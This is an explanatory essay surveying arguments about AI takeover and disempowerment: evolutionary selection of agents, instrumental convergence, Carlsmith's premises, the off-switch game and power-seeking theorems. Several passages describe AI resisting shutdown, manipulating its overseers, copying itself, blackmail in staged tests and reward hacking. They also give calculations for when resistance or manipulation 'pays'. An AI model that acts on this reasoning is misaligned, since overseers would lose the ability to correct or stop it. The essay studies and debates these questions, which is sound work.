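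In the example of the looser rule, which side would be right depends on how many loose agents inspectors catch. Companies copied the loose agents 10% more often than the strict ones. Suppose inspectors catch and scrap a fifth of the loose agents each round. The ratio of loose to strict agents is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the loose agents die out, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. If inspectors catch only one in twenty, the factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 and the loose agents spread, as Hendrycks would expect. The break-even rate is one in eleven, and a larger commercial advantage would raise it.

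Much therefore depends on how well inspectors could keep up. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper that gives reasons to doubt they could. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape human control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Imperfect control also favours whatever gets past it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. An AI could do harm this way without being brilliant, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain.

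Boudry replied that today's AIs are still domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and that tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in a million runs has only about a 1% chance of turning up in ten thousand tests. Müller and his colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. Copying alone is not evolution, because selection requires variation, but it would give an AI one of the means of reproducing without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral.

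Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders chose animals by their visible traits long before anyone knew about genes. But an AI might be able to tell when someone was testing it and behave accordingly. He and Friederich considered this objection in their earlier paper and found it close to circular, because an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. But selection can produce this behavior without the AI planning it, just as stick insects evolved to look like twigs without intending to. If some agents happen to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, inspectors will scrap the agents that misbehave openly and leave the ones that pass to spread.

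Boudry also says that AI systems have no drives of their own and will sit idle until someone asks them for something. This describes a chatbot better than an agent with a long-running task, and Hendrycks's argument does not require AI to have drives. Boudry further notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But parasites depend on their hosts to live, so the comparison is reassuring only as long as AI needs people.

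Even so, the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Boudry accepts that selection can act on machines, and wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that it "works in silico just as well as in carbon". He and Friederich also accept that AIs competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger, and both he and Müller's group support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. To enforce such a ban, regulators would need to know when a system has come close to evolving on its own. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026). The share of copies made without human approval would be an obvious measure.

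People still control which AI systems reproduce, so Hendrycks's conclusion does not describe AI development today. It would become plausible if agents could pay for their own computing power and make altered copies of themselves. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a superintelligent AI would more likely plan its own evolution than leave it to blind selection. They may be right, but people would no longer control which systems reproduce in that case either.

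### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies and governments could also displace people with AIs that do exactly as they are told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

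Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI did the work instead, the money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted.

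Governments have similar reasons to look after people. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and past governments provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even tyrannies have so far had to keep enough people alive and cooperative to function. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, with AI to do its policing, could ignore its citizens and still function.

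Culture has had a similar safeguard. Harmful beliefs have often spread, but those that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. AI systems that wrote, recommended and repeated material for one another could keep such beliefs going without human followers.

Companies and governments might replace people with AI even if most people disliked it. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose to one that lets the AI decide. Workers have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to take over, so fewer people can step in if the AI fails. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politicians who might otherwise have restrained them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their causes, classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused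 by many systems rather than one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for important work, people would keep some bargaining power. Slow change also gives them time to react. A sudden rise in unemployment might bring down a government long before machines had replaced the voters.

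Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most of them do not work, but democracies pay them pensions and politicians court their votes, so institutions can evidently serve people whose labour they do not need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a state can neglect a group much more easily when the whole population has lost its bargaining power.

Alternatively, a few people might keep control. If the owners of AI companies could still direct their machines, power would pass to those owners rather than to the AIs, though this might make little difference to most people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners could keep up, because the AIs would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

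### Wages below subsistence

Few employers will pay a person much more for a task than an AI would cost. If an AI can do the work a bookkeeper does in an hour for 50 cents, a bookkeeper who needs three dollars an hour for food and rent will find it hard to earn that much. Comparative advantage means people would still have something worth selling, but it does not guarantee a price they could live on.

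The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. There was always some wage at which employers would have kept the horses on, he noted, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

Wages could rise before they fall, so rising pay is poor evidence that workers are safe. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, the tasks AI cannot yet do limit how much can be produced, so the people who can do them earn more. As the list of such tasks shrinks, more people compete for what is left, and wages collapse before automation is complete.

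One objection is that as long as chips are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn the most and leave other work to people at a reasonable wage. This protects workers until companies have built enough chips and power stations, which might take a long time.

People may also prefer to buy some things from other people. Spectators still follow human chess tournaments, for example, even though programs play better. Such work could support many people if their customers had money, but with few other jobs available, that money would have to come from property or the state.

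A more basic weakness in the comparison with horses is that horses owned nothing and could not vote. People without a wage can live on shares, rent or a state income, so their income can stay above subsistence even if wages fall below it. The argument that companies would hurt themselves by impoverishing their customers is less reassuring, because companies can sell to one another. Data centres, for example, use a great deal of electricity but need no food or clothing.

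Whether income from property would be enough depends on what people had to buy with it. Suppose that people's share of all income fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew a hundredfold. They could buy as many shoes and films as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say in what the economy is for. But the supply of land does not grow with the economy. If every buyer spent the same fraction of income on land, people would end up with about 1% of it. Farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, so with present methods 1% could not feed eight billion people. Kulveit and colleagues use the term absolute disempowerment for cases where people struggle to meet even basic needs in a rich economy.

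The calculation is too pessimistic if AI businesses want little land relative to the money they make, as most software companies do today. A government could also forbid the sale of farmland for other uses, or pay everyone an income that rose with the price of food. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government would have little incentive to do so once it no longer depended on its citizens.

Countries that depend on oil revenue have faced a milder version of this problem. Many oil-rich governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much and have given those citizens little say, though scholars disagree about how much oil is to blame. Norway has saved much of its oil money in a fund for future generations. But it was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, so its voters could claim the money while the government still depended on them.

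## Why would an AI without hostility treat people as an obstacle?

An AI agent that makes plans has to take people into account, because they can affect whether its plans succeed. It might therefore treat them as an obstacle even if its goal has nothing to do with them. By contrast, a company can replace its bookkeepers with software without thinking about what becomes of them.

### From a chess robot to a general claim

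In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers were very careful, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even though nobody had programmed it to. The robot predicts the results of each possible action and picks the one that leads to the most good chess. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so other things being equal, it picks actions that keep it running.

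*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that a chess-playing robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. It would also benefit from keeping copies of itself in many places, so that losing any one of them mattered less. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless someone counteracts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument, although some audience members had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

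*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches. That is true of Deep Blue, but Omohundro's argument is about agents that can also act outside the game.

Bostrom turned the argument into a general thesis. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. He discusses five of them and gives exceptions to each.

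| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working on its final goal | The agent has copies that would carry on |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its present final goals) | A future self with other goals would not finish the job | Others will cooperate only if the agent changes its goals |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent can get reliable advice, or thinking costs too much |
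| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same materials | A tool costs more to develop than it is worth |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | The agent has no cheap way to gather or use them, or equally strong rivals already hold them |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops needing its intelligence. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

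An AI without hostility could still treat people as an obstacle because they use resources it wants and can interfere with its plans. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By the same reasoning, it would have a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it to fetch tea.

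### How strong is the reason?

The strength of an AI's reason to treat people as an obstacle matters as much as whether it has one. Two invented examples, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, show what that strength depends on.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, and its output is the square root of the number it uses. With all 100 it makes 10. If it has to reserve 5 for people to live on, it uses 95 and makes about 9.75. Keeping people alive therefore reduces its output by about 2.5%.

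The shadow price of a constraint is how much more of its goal an agent could achieve if the constraint were relaxed by one unit. Here, one more unit of resources would add about 0.05 to the agent's output. That is low because each extra unit adds less than the one before, with the first adding 1 and the hundredth a twentieth as much.

An agent that cares only about output will take the last 5 units to gain 0.25, provided that it loses less than 0.25 in taking them. But if it values human survival as much as 0.3 of output, it will leave people alone. So a small weight on human survival can be enough when protecting people reduces output only slightly. This result depends on output being the square root of the resources used. If output were instead a tenth of those resources, reserving 5 units would reduce it by 0.5, and a weight of 0.3 would not be enough to protect people.

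An agent satisfied with an output of 9 needs only 81 of the 100 units. It can reserve 5 for people and still have 14 left over, so the shadow price of their survival is zero, meaning that keeping them alive doesn't reduce the agent's ability to reach its goal.

Even an agent with a limited goal might keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do. An agent that wants to be *as sure as possible* of reaching its goal would therefore have a use for everything people own, while one that stops when it is 99% sure might not.

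In the other example, which concerns interference, an agent will produce 10 if it keeps running and nothing if people switch it off, and there is a 10% chance they will. If it accepts this risk, it can expect to produce 0.9 × 10 = 9. Resisting uses up 0.2 whether or not it works. If resistance succeeds, the agent keeps running, and if it fails, people switch the agent off.

Resisting is worth 10(1 − p) − 0.2, where p is the chance that resistance fails. This is more than 9 only if p is below 0.08, so resisting is the better choice only if the agent is more than 92% sure of winning.

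Suppose an AI's goal is worth 10 to it, and resisting shutdown uses up 0.2 whether or not it works. If the chance of shutdown is only 2%, going along with people is worth 9.8, and resisting is worth no more than that even if it is sure to succeed. But if the AI expects people to shut it down for certain, going along is worth nothing. It then has only the 0.2 to lose, so resisting is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is below 98%.

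Omohundro's robot and Russell's coffee-fetcher have a reason to resist shutdown however small the risk of it, because neither example includes a downside to resisting. Adding a downside changes the conclusion more for weak agents than for strong ones. If a system becomes capable enough to cut its chance of failure from 30% to 3%, it crosses the 8% threshold at which resisting becomes worthwhile, even though its goal hasn't changed.

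### Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a complete argument for how AI's pursuit of power could lead to the loss of humanity's future in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He tries not to rely on models of agents that maximise a single quantity, like the agents in the examples above. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The percentages are the probabilities he gave in 2021 for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

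1. It will become possible and affordable to build sufficiently powerful AI agents (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This will grow until it disempowers all of humanity (40%).
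6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. The usual defence of premise 4 is that power is useful for many goals, and one defence of premise 3 is that it is hard to think of a useful goal that power would not help achieve. Premise 5 needs separate support, because an agent can seek power and fail to get it. By Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, humanity would be more likely than not to avoid complete disempowerment even if the first four premises held.

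*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds a precondition that is implicit in the chess and coffee examples, which is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. An agent without some of this knowledge could hardly make plans about its own off switch.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

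The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people who defend this argument move too quickly between three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power may be useful for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the strongest claim, that these agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

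Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he does little to pursue it beyond hoping to be paid every month. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to take over the world, and he thinks this is partly because most would not enjoy ruling it.

The distinction is sound, and the square-root example shows why it matters. The agent that cared slightly about people left the last 5 units alone, even though they were useful to it. But Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing banks. An agent that cared only about money would rob one if it was sure of getting away with it. So the dispute is now about whether AI systems will have other values that hold them back, and how strong those values will be.

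Thorstad may also be asking for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. His strongest claim concerns a wide range of agents, whereas premise 4 says only that *some* misaligned agents will seek power, and even one could be enough. However, if only a few agents seek power, premise 5 becomes harder to defend, because everyone else, including the other AIs, could work to stop them.

Thorstad then considers what he calls the argument from misalignment, which is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AIs and that these AIs would pursue power to catastrophic lengths. He replies that "misaligned" is too broad a term. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that the amount it could get outweighed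 any concern for people.

There are three reasons to expect misalignment this severe. Trainers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and a system can earn that reward without doing what they want. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Finally, a system with a dangerous goal would have good reason to hide it.

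Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen but doubts they will be severe enough in more capable systems. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and said it would not cause unnecessary harm.

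One old worry is that a superintelligence might follow an instruction to the letter because it could not tell what people meant. Language models usually can tell, which is a good answer to that worry. The evidence includes what they do as well as what they say, since millions of people give them loosely worded tasks every day and mostly get what they had in mind.

But an AI can explain why an act is wrong and still do it, as an embezzler can. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes staged tests in which several models blackmailed or otherwise acted against the people who could shut them down. Presumably most of those models could have explained soundly why blackmail is wrong.

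Another problem with the exchange is that Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine having a certain goal, which is very different from giving it that goal. OpenAI had already trained the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and it answered accordingly. The worry about stand-ins is that training itself will reward the wrong thing. To test that, researchers would have to train a model on a faulty reward and then watch what it does when it can act on what it learned.

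Thorstad is also right that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal has been nearly severe enough to support the argument. But the harm a bad goal can do depends on how much power the agent has, and an agent that can only move a figure around a video game can do little harm whatever its goal. The mildness of past failures is therefore weak evidence about more powerful systems.

None of this establishes Carlsmith's conclusion. Thorstad claims only that the usual arguments fail to support it, and for the informal argument he is right that a large gap remains between "useful" and "pursued at any cost". (Some researchers have tried to close the gap with theorems about which choices most goals favour, and Thorstad disputes those as well.)

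### "Intelligence brings no drive to dominate"

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fear of AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. People often want to dominate one another because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers have no need to build that desire into a machine. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2019.

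Critics such as Pinker are right that ability alone gives a machine no ambition. Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligence could want nothing but more digits of pi. But Pinker and Bostrom disagree about what follows. Omohundro's robot has no desire to dominate anyone, and resists people only because they might stop it from playing chess. Pinker's objection is a good reply to the picture of AI as an ambitious rival, but it does not refute Omohundro's argument.

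LeCun and Russell debated this question on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a simple model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, although it has no hatred or desire for power. LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot without safeguards, and that designers could add terms to its objective as they discovered bad behaviour.

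Companies deal with most faulty products that way, which is a good reason to expect early failures to get fixed. The argument is less convincing for an agent capable enough to interfere with the repair, because an agent has a reason to keep its present goals. LeCun's method works if dangerous behaviour appears while people can still correct it, but not if the first serious sign comes from a system that can already prevent correction. Russell's model is also one-sided, since pressing the button has no drawback and always works. If pressing it had a drawback and might fail, the robot would have to do the calculation in the shutdown example.

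### Would a superintelligence keep a foolish goal?

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence to overpower humanity, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only if intelligence means just skill at finding means to a given end. A system with only that skill might not be able to defeat humanity, while one with general intelligence might reflect on a goal such as making paperclips and decide it wasn't worth pursuing.

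Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by booking all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom accepts that a goal may be irrational in some deeper sense and asks only whether a system with that goal could be very good at achieving it.

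Müller and Cannon can answer that defeating humanity would take more than this. An agent would have to understand laws, friendships and moral arguments, and perhaps nobody could understand all that without starting to question their own aims. But an agent can understand a value without sharing it, just as a historian can explain why medieval pilgrims walked to Santiago without wanting to make the journey. And an agent that questions its goal needs some standard to judge it by. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will conclude that making paperclips is a good goal.

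The objection is stronger against an agent with many loosely connected goals. People revise their aims when they notice that two conflict, and a system trained on human writing may have similar conflicts. Reflection could then change what it wants, though not necessarily in people's favour. Clark replies to Müller and Cannon that a dangerous goal does not have to be simple or fixed by design, as long as it is settled in practice. He concedes that he has assumed a highly capable system can have a settled goal, and that this might be wrong.

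### An AI that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out unsure what those preferences are. They would learn them by observing what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because an attempt to do so would be evidence that it was about to do something they did not want.

"The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, analyzes mathematically when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. To use made-up numbers, suppose a household robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows whether the plan is good and stops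 it only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by its own standards when the owner can stop it.

Deferring is worth less if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose the owner misjudges the plan a fraction e of the time, whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which is less than the 2 from going ahead once the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9, and deferring is better only if the owner is wrong less than 5% of the time. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, as here, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

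A machine that learns a great deal about human preferences may therefore lose its reason to defer. That might be harmless if it has learned what people want, but a machine that is confident and mistaken is dangerous. Clark cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a machine with false assumptions about people can resist correction even within Russell's scheme. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also noticed that if the machine can find out what people want in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch first, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

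Clark also argues that developers do not build present systems this way. They usually train a model against a fixed stand-in for human judgement, and nothing in that process makes the model keep track of how unsure it should be about its objective. Russell's proposal shows that intelligence does not inevitably give a system a reason to resist shutdown. It is still an open question whether anyone can train a large language model to have the right sort of uncertainty and keep it.

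### An incentive against human override

In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark of Eastern University in Pennsylvania asks what follows for an agent without that uncertainty. He revised the preprint with extensive help from AI models, and he says their reviews are no substitute for peer review.

His argument starts with an agent whose goal takes time to achieve. The agent has to stay in operation and keep the same goal until it finishes, and people can stop or redirect it at any point before then. If the agent expects such an intervention to set back its goal, it can expect to achieve less as intervention becomes more likely. Other things being equal, it therefore has a reason to prefer that people be less likely to intervene. In the shutdown example, the chance of intervention is 10% and the agent would lose 10 if it happened, so the expected loss from human override is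 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of goals, so critics can ask how those goals should be sampled. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found only modest tendencies, such as a bias towards keeping options open. According to Clark, Gallow concluded that we should not consider such an agent more likely than not to act to preserve itself. Clark does not need to assume how goals are distributed, because his argument applies to each goal separately, provided that the goal and the agent meet his conditions.

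Clark's claim depends mostly on its conditions. The agent must be what he calls "settled", meaning that it sees no value in human intervention as information about its goal or as a way to catch its own mistakes. Its goal must also be achievable without people being alive and well. Clark admits that with these conditions his claim is close to true by definition. He also accepts that an agent with an incentive to reduce human control won't necessarily act on it. The incentive may be tiny, and it affects what the agent does only if the agent has a way of reducing that control whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If people have hardly any reason to stop a well-behaved agent, the agent has hardly anything to gain by preventing them from doing so, as in the case of the 2% risk.

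Removing people is also only one of several possible responses. An agent could accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or move to computers they don't control. Clark thinks openly trying to remove people has serious drawbacks, because failure is the surest way to provoke a shutdown and success would leave the agent without the people who supply its electricity and spare parts. He compares the agent with employees and companies, which almost never get rid of those who have authority over them but often lobby them, keep information from them or become too important to replace. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because it holds best while an AI depends on people about as much as a company does.

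Clark's most original argument concerns an AI that values human welfare. Such an AI has no reason to kill everyone, since that would destroy what it values, but it might have a reason to manipulate the few people who can switch it off. Clark guesses that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators. Suppose the AI adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulating these people took away all their welfare. If welfare is spread evenly, the total would fall by about 2.5 parts per million. An AI confident that it could do more good than that without interference would consider the manipulation worthwhile.

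The result would not follow if the AI treated manipulation as forbidden whatever the benefits, counted the loss of control as a harm to everyone it governs, or expected its overseers to catch enough of its mistakes. The last exception resembles Russell's proposal. Clark acknowledges all three exceptions. But the argument shows that an AI could care about people's welfare without accepting their authority, and could treat its overseers as an obstacle for the sake of everyone else.

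Clark also tested whether AI models could reach his basic conclusion. He gave eight models from different companies the premises, without the paper's vocabulary, and asked what followed. Six of them concluded in most of their answers that the agent would have a reason to make human intervention less likely or less effective. An AI model scored the answers, and each model gave at most ten. Still, the test complicates Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, since language models can evidently explain both why an agent would resist human control and why it would be wrong to give everyone cancer. We can't tell from either explanation what a model would do if it had access to its off switch.

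## Do theorems show that most goals lead to seeking power?

Bostrom claimed that some instrumental goals would help with "a wide range" of final goals, which leaves open how wide the range is and how to measure it. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to answer this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), with what they describe as the first formal theory of the subject. They wanted to clarify a dispute between Omohundro and Bostrom, who expected very capable agents to seek power, and critics such as Pinker and LeCun, who thought the two were reading human ambitions into machines. The paper proves that in certain environments most goals are best served by keeping options open, even for an agent with no ambition built in.

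### States, rewards and power

The model is a Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning. The agent is in one of a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function R, which gives each state s a number, R(s), that the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

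A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 when it comes two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the largest possible total discounted reward. V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

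Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In the model, this means how well the agent could do from a given state on average, over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't choose where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

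Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its discounted total is R(s)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(s), which averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent at a fork can move to either of two states and stay there. It will pick the one with the larger reward, which averages 2/3, so the fork has a power of 2/3. A fork with nine branches has a power of 9/10. The agent has more power at a fork because it can choose where to go after learning its goal.

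### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so instead of counting them, Turner and colleagues take any one and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, rewards of 9, 4 and 1 can be assigned to three states in six ways, and each state gets the 9 in two of them.

They compare this to a vote in which each of the six versions counts as one vote for the action that would be best if that version were the agent's goal. An action wins for "most" reward functions if it gets at least as many votes as the alternative, whichever reward function the count starts from. The result therefore doesn't depend on a guess about which goals are likely, but it counts all six versions equally, even if designers would never choose some of them.

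The main results differ in what they assume about the environment and about the agent's patience.

The result about options compares two actions that lead to separate regions. Suppose the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one, so the agent can do everything there that it could do in the smaller region, only with different states. For most reward functions, entering the larger region then gives the agent at least as much power as entering the smaller one, and it is the best action at least as often. This holds for any discount rate, but only if the copy is exact and the agent can't reach either region by another route.

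The result about final outcomes does not need such a close match, but it assumes an extremely patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so what happens along the way does not matter. The agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes, meaning states or cycles of states in which it can remain. Shutdown is only one lasting outcome, so the agent tends to avoid it if it can reach others. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, turning towards a nearby ghost ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of lasting outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

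Seeking power is sometimes a detour, so neither result is true merely by definition. Suppose a long road leads to three lasting outcomes and a short cut leads to only two of them. If each outcome's reward is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the long road offers a power of 3/4 and the short cut 2/3. But an agent that prefers to arrive sooner takes the short cut whenever it leads to the agent's favourite outcome, which is two times in three.

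### The smallest case

Three outcomes are enough to show the basic idea. An agent can shut down, or continue and choose between two other lasting outcomes. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each outcome is equally likely to have the largest reward. Shutdown is therefore best one time in three, and a patient agent continues two times in three. With n other outcomes, shutdown is best one time in n + 1, so with 99 others it is best one time in a hundred.

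The agent's patience matters. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for shutting down with the reward for standing at the fork. So it shuts down half the time, no matter how many outcomes lie beyond the fork.

The count also doesn't measure how much reward the agent would lose by shutting down. If rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, shutdown yields 0.5 on average, while a free choice among all three outcomes yields 0.75, so the average loss is 0.25. With 99 outcomes besides shutdown, the average loss is about 0.49. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown rises from 67% to 99%, but the average loss only roughly doubles and can never exceed 0.5. An agent facing the average loss would accept shutdown if resisting reduced its reward by more than that.

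### Does avoiding shutdown mean disempowering people?

Thorstad, who distinguishes between finding power useful and pursuing it to the point of catastrophe, objects that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. The claim that an AI would resist being switched off helps to explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that an AI would try to do so. He also objects that power in the formula means only the ability to achieve goals, which an agent might want in order to help people or save the whales.

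The best reply is that people control the off switch, so an AI that disables it has already taken some control away from them. Turner and colleagues write that an agent maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. If people can build another switch, the AI has a reason to interfere with that too.

But the model contains no people. Shutdown is a state that the agent enters or avoids, and the theorems do not show whether it would avoid shutdown by behaving well, copying itself or disabling its operators. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they have not yet formalized when seeking power takes power from other agents. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the theorems as a proof that AI would disempower humanity. The theorems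 support a narrower claim about agents avoiding shutdown, which would be dangerous if disabling people were the best way to avoid it.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the same counting argument can show that most goals favour a harmless outcome. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

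If Dreamland has eight lasting states and the world outside has two, and all ten rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland 80% of the time. The only change is that eight Dreamland states have replaced the single shutdown state, which was best one time in three.

Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers could remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they abandon the assumption the theorem's counting depends on.

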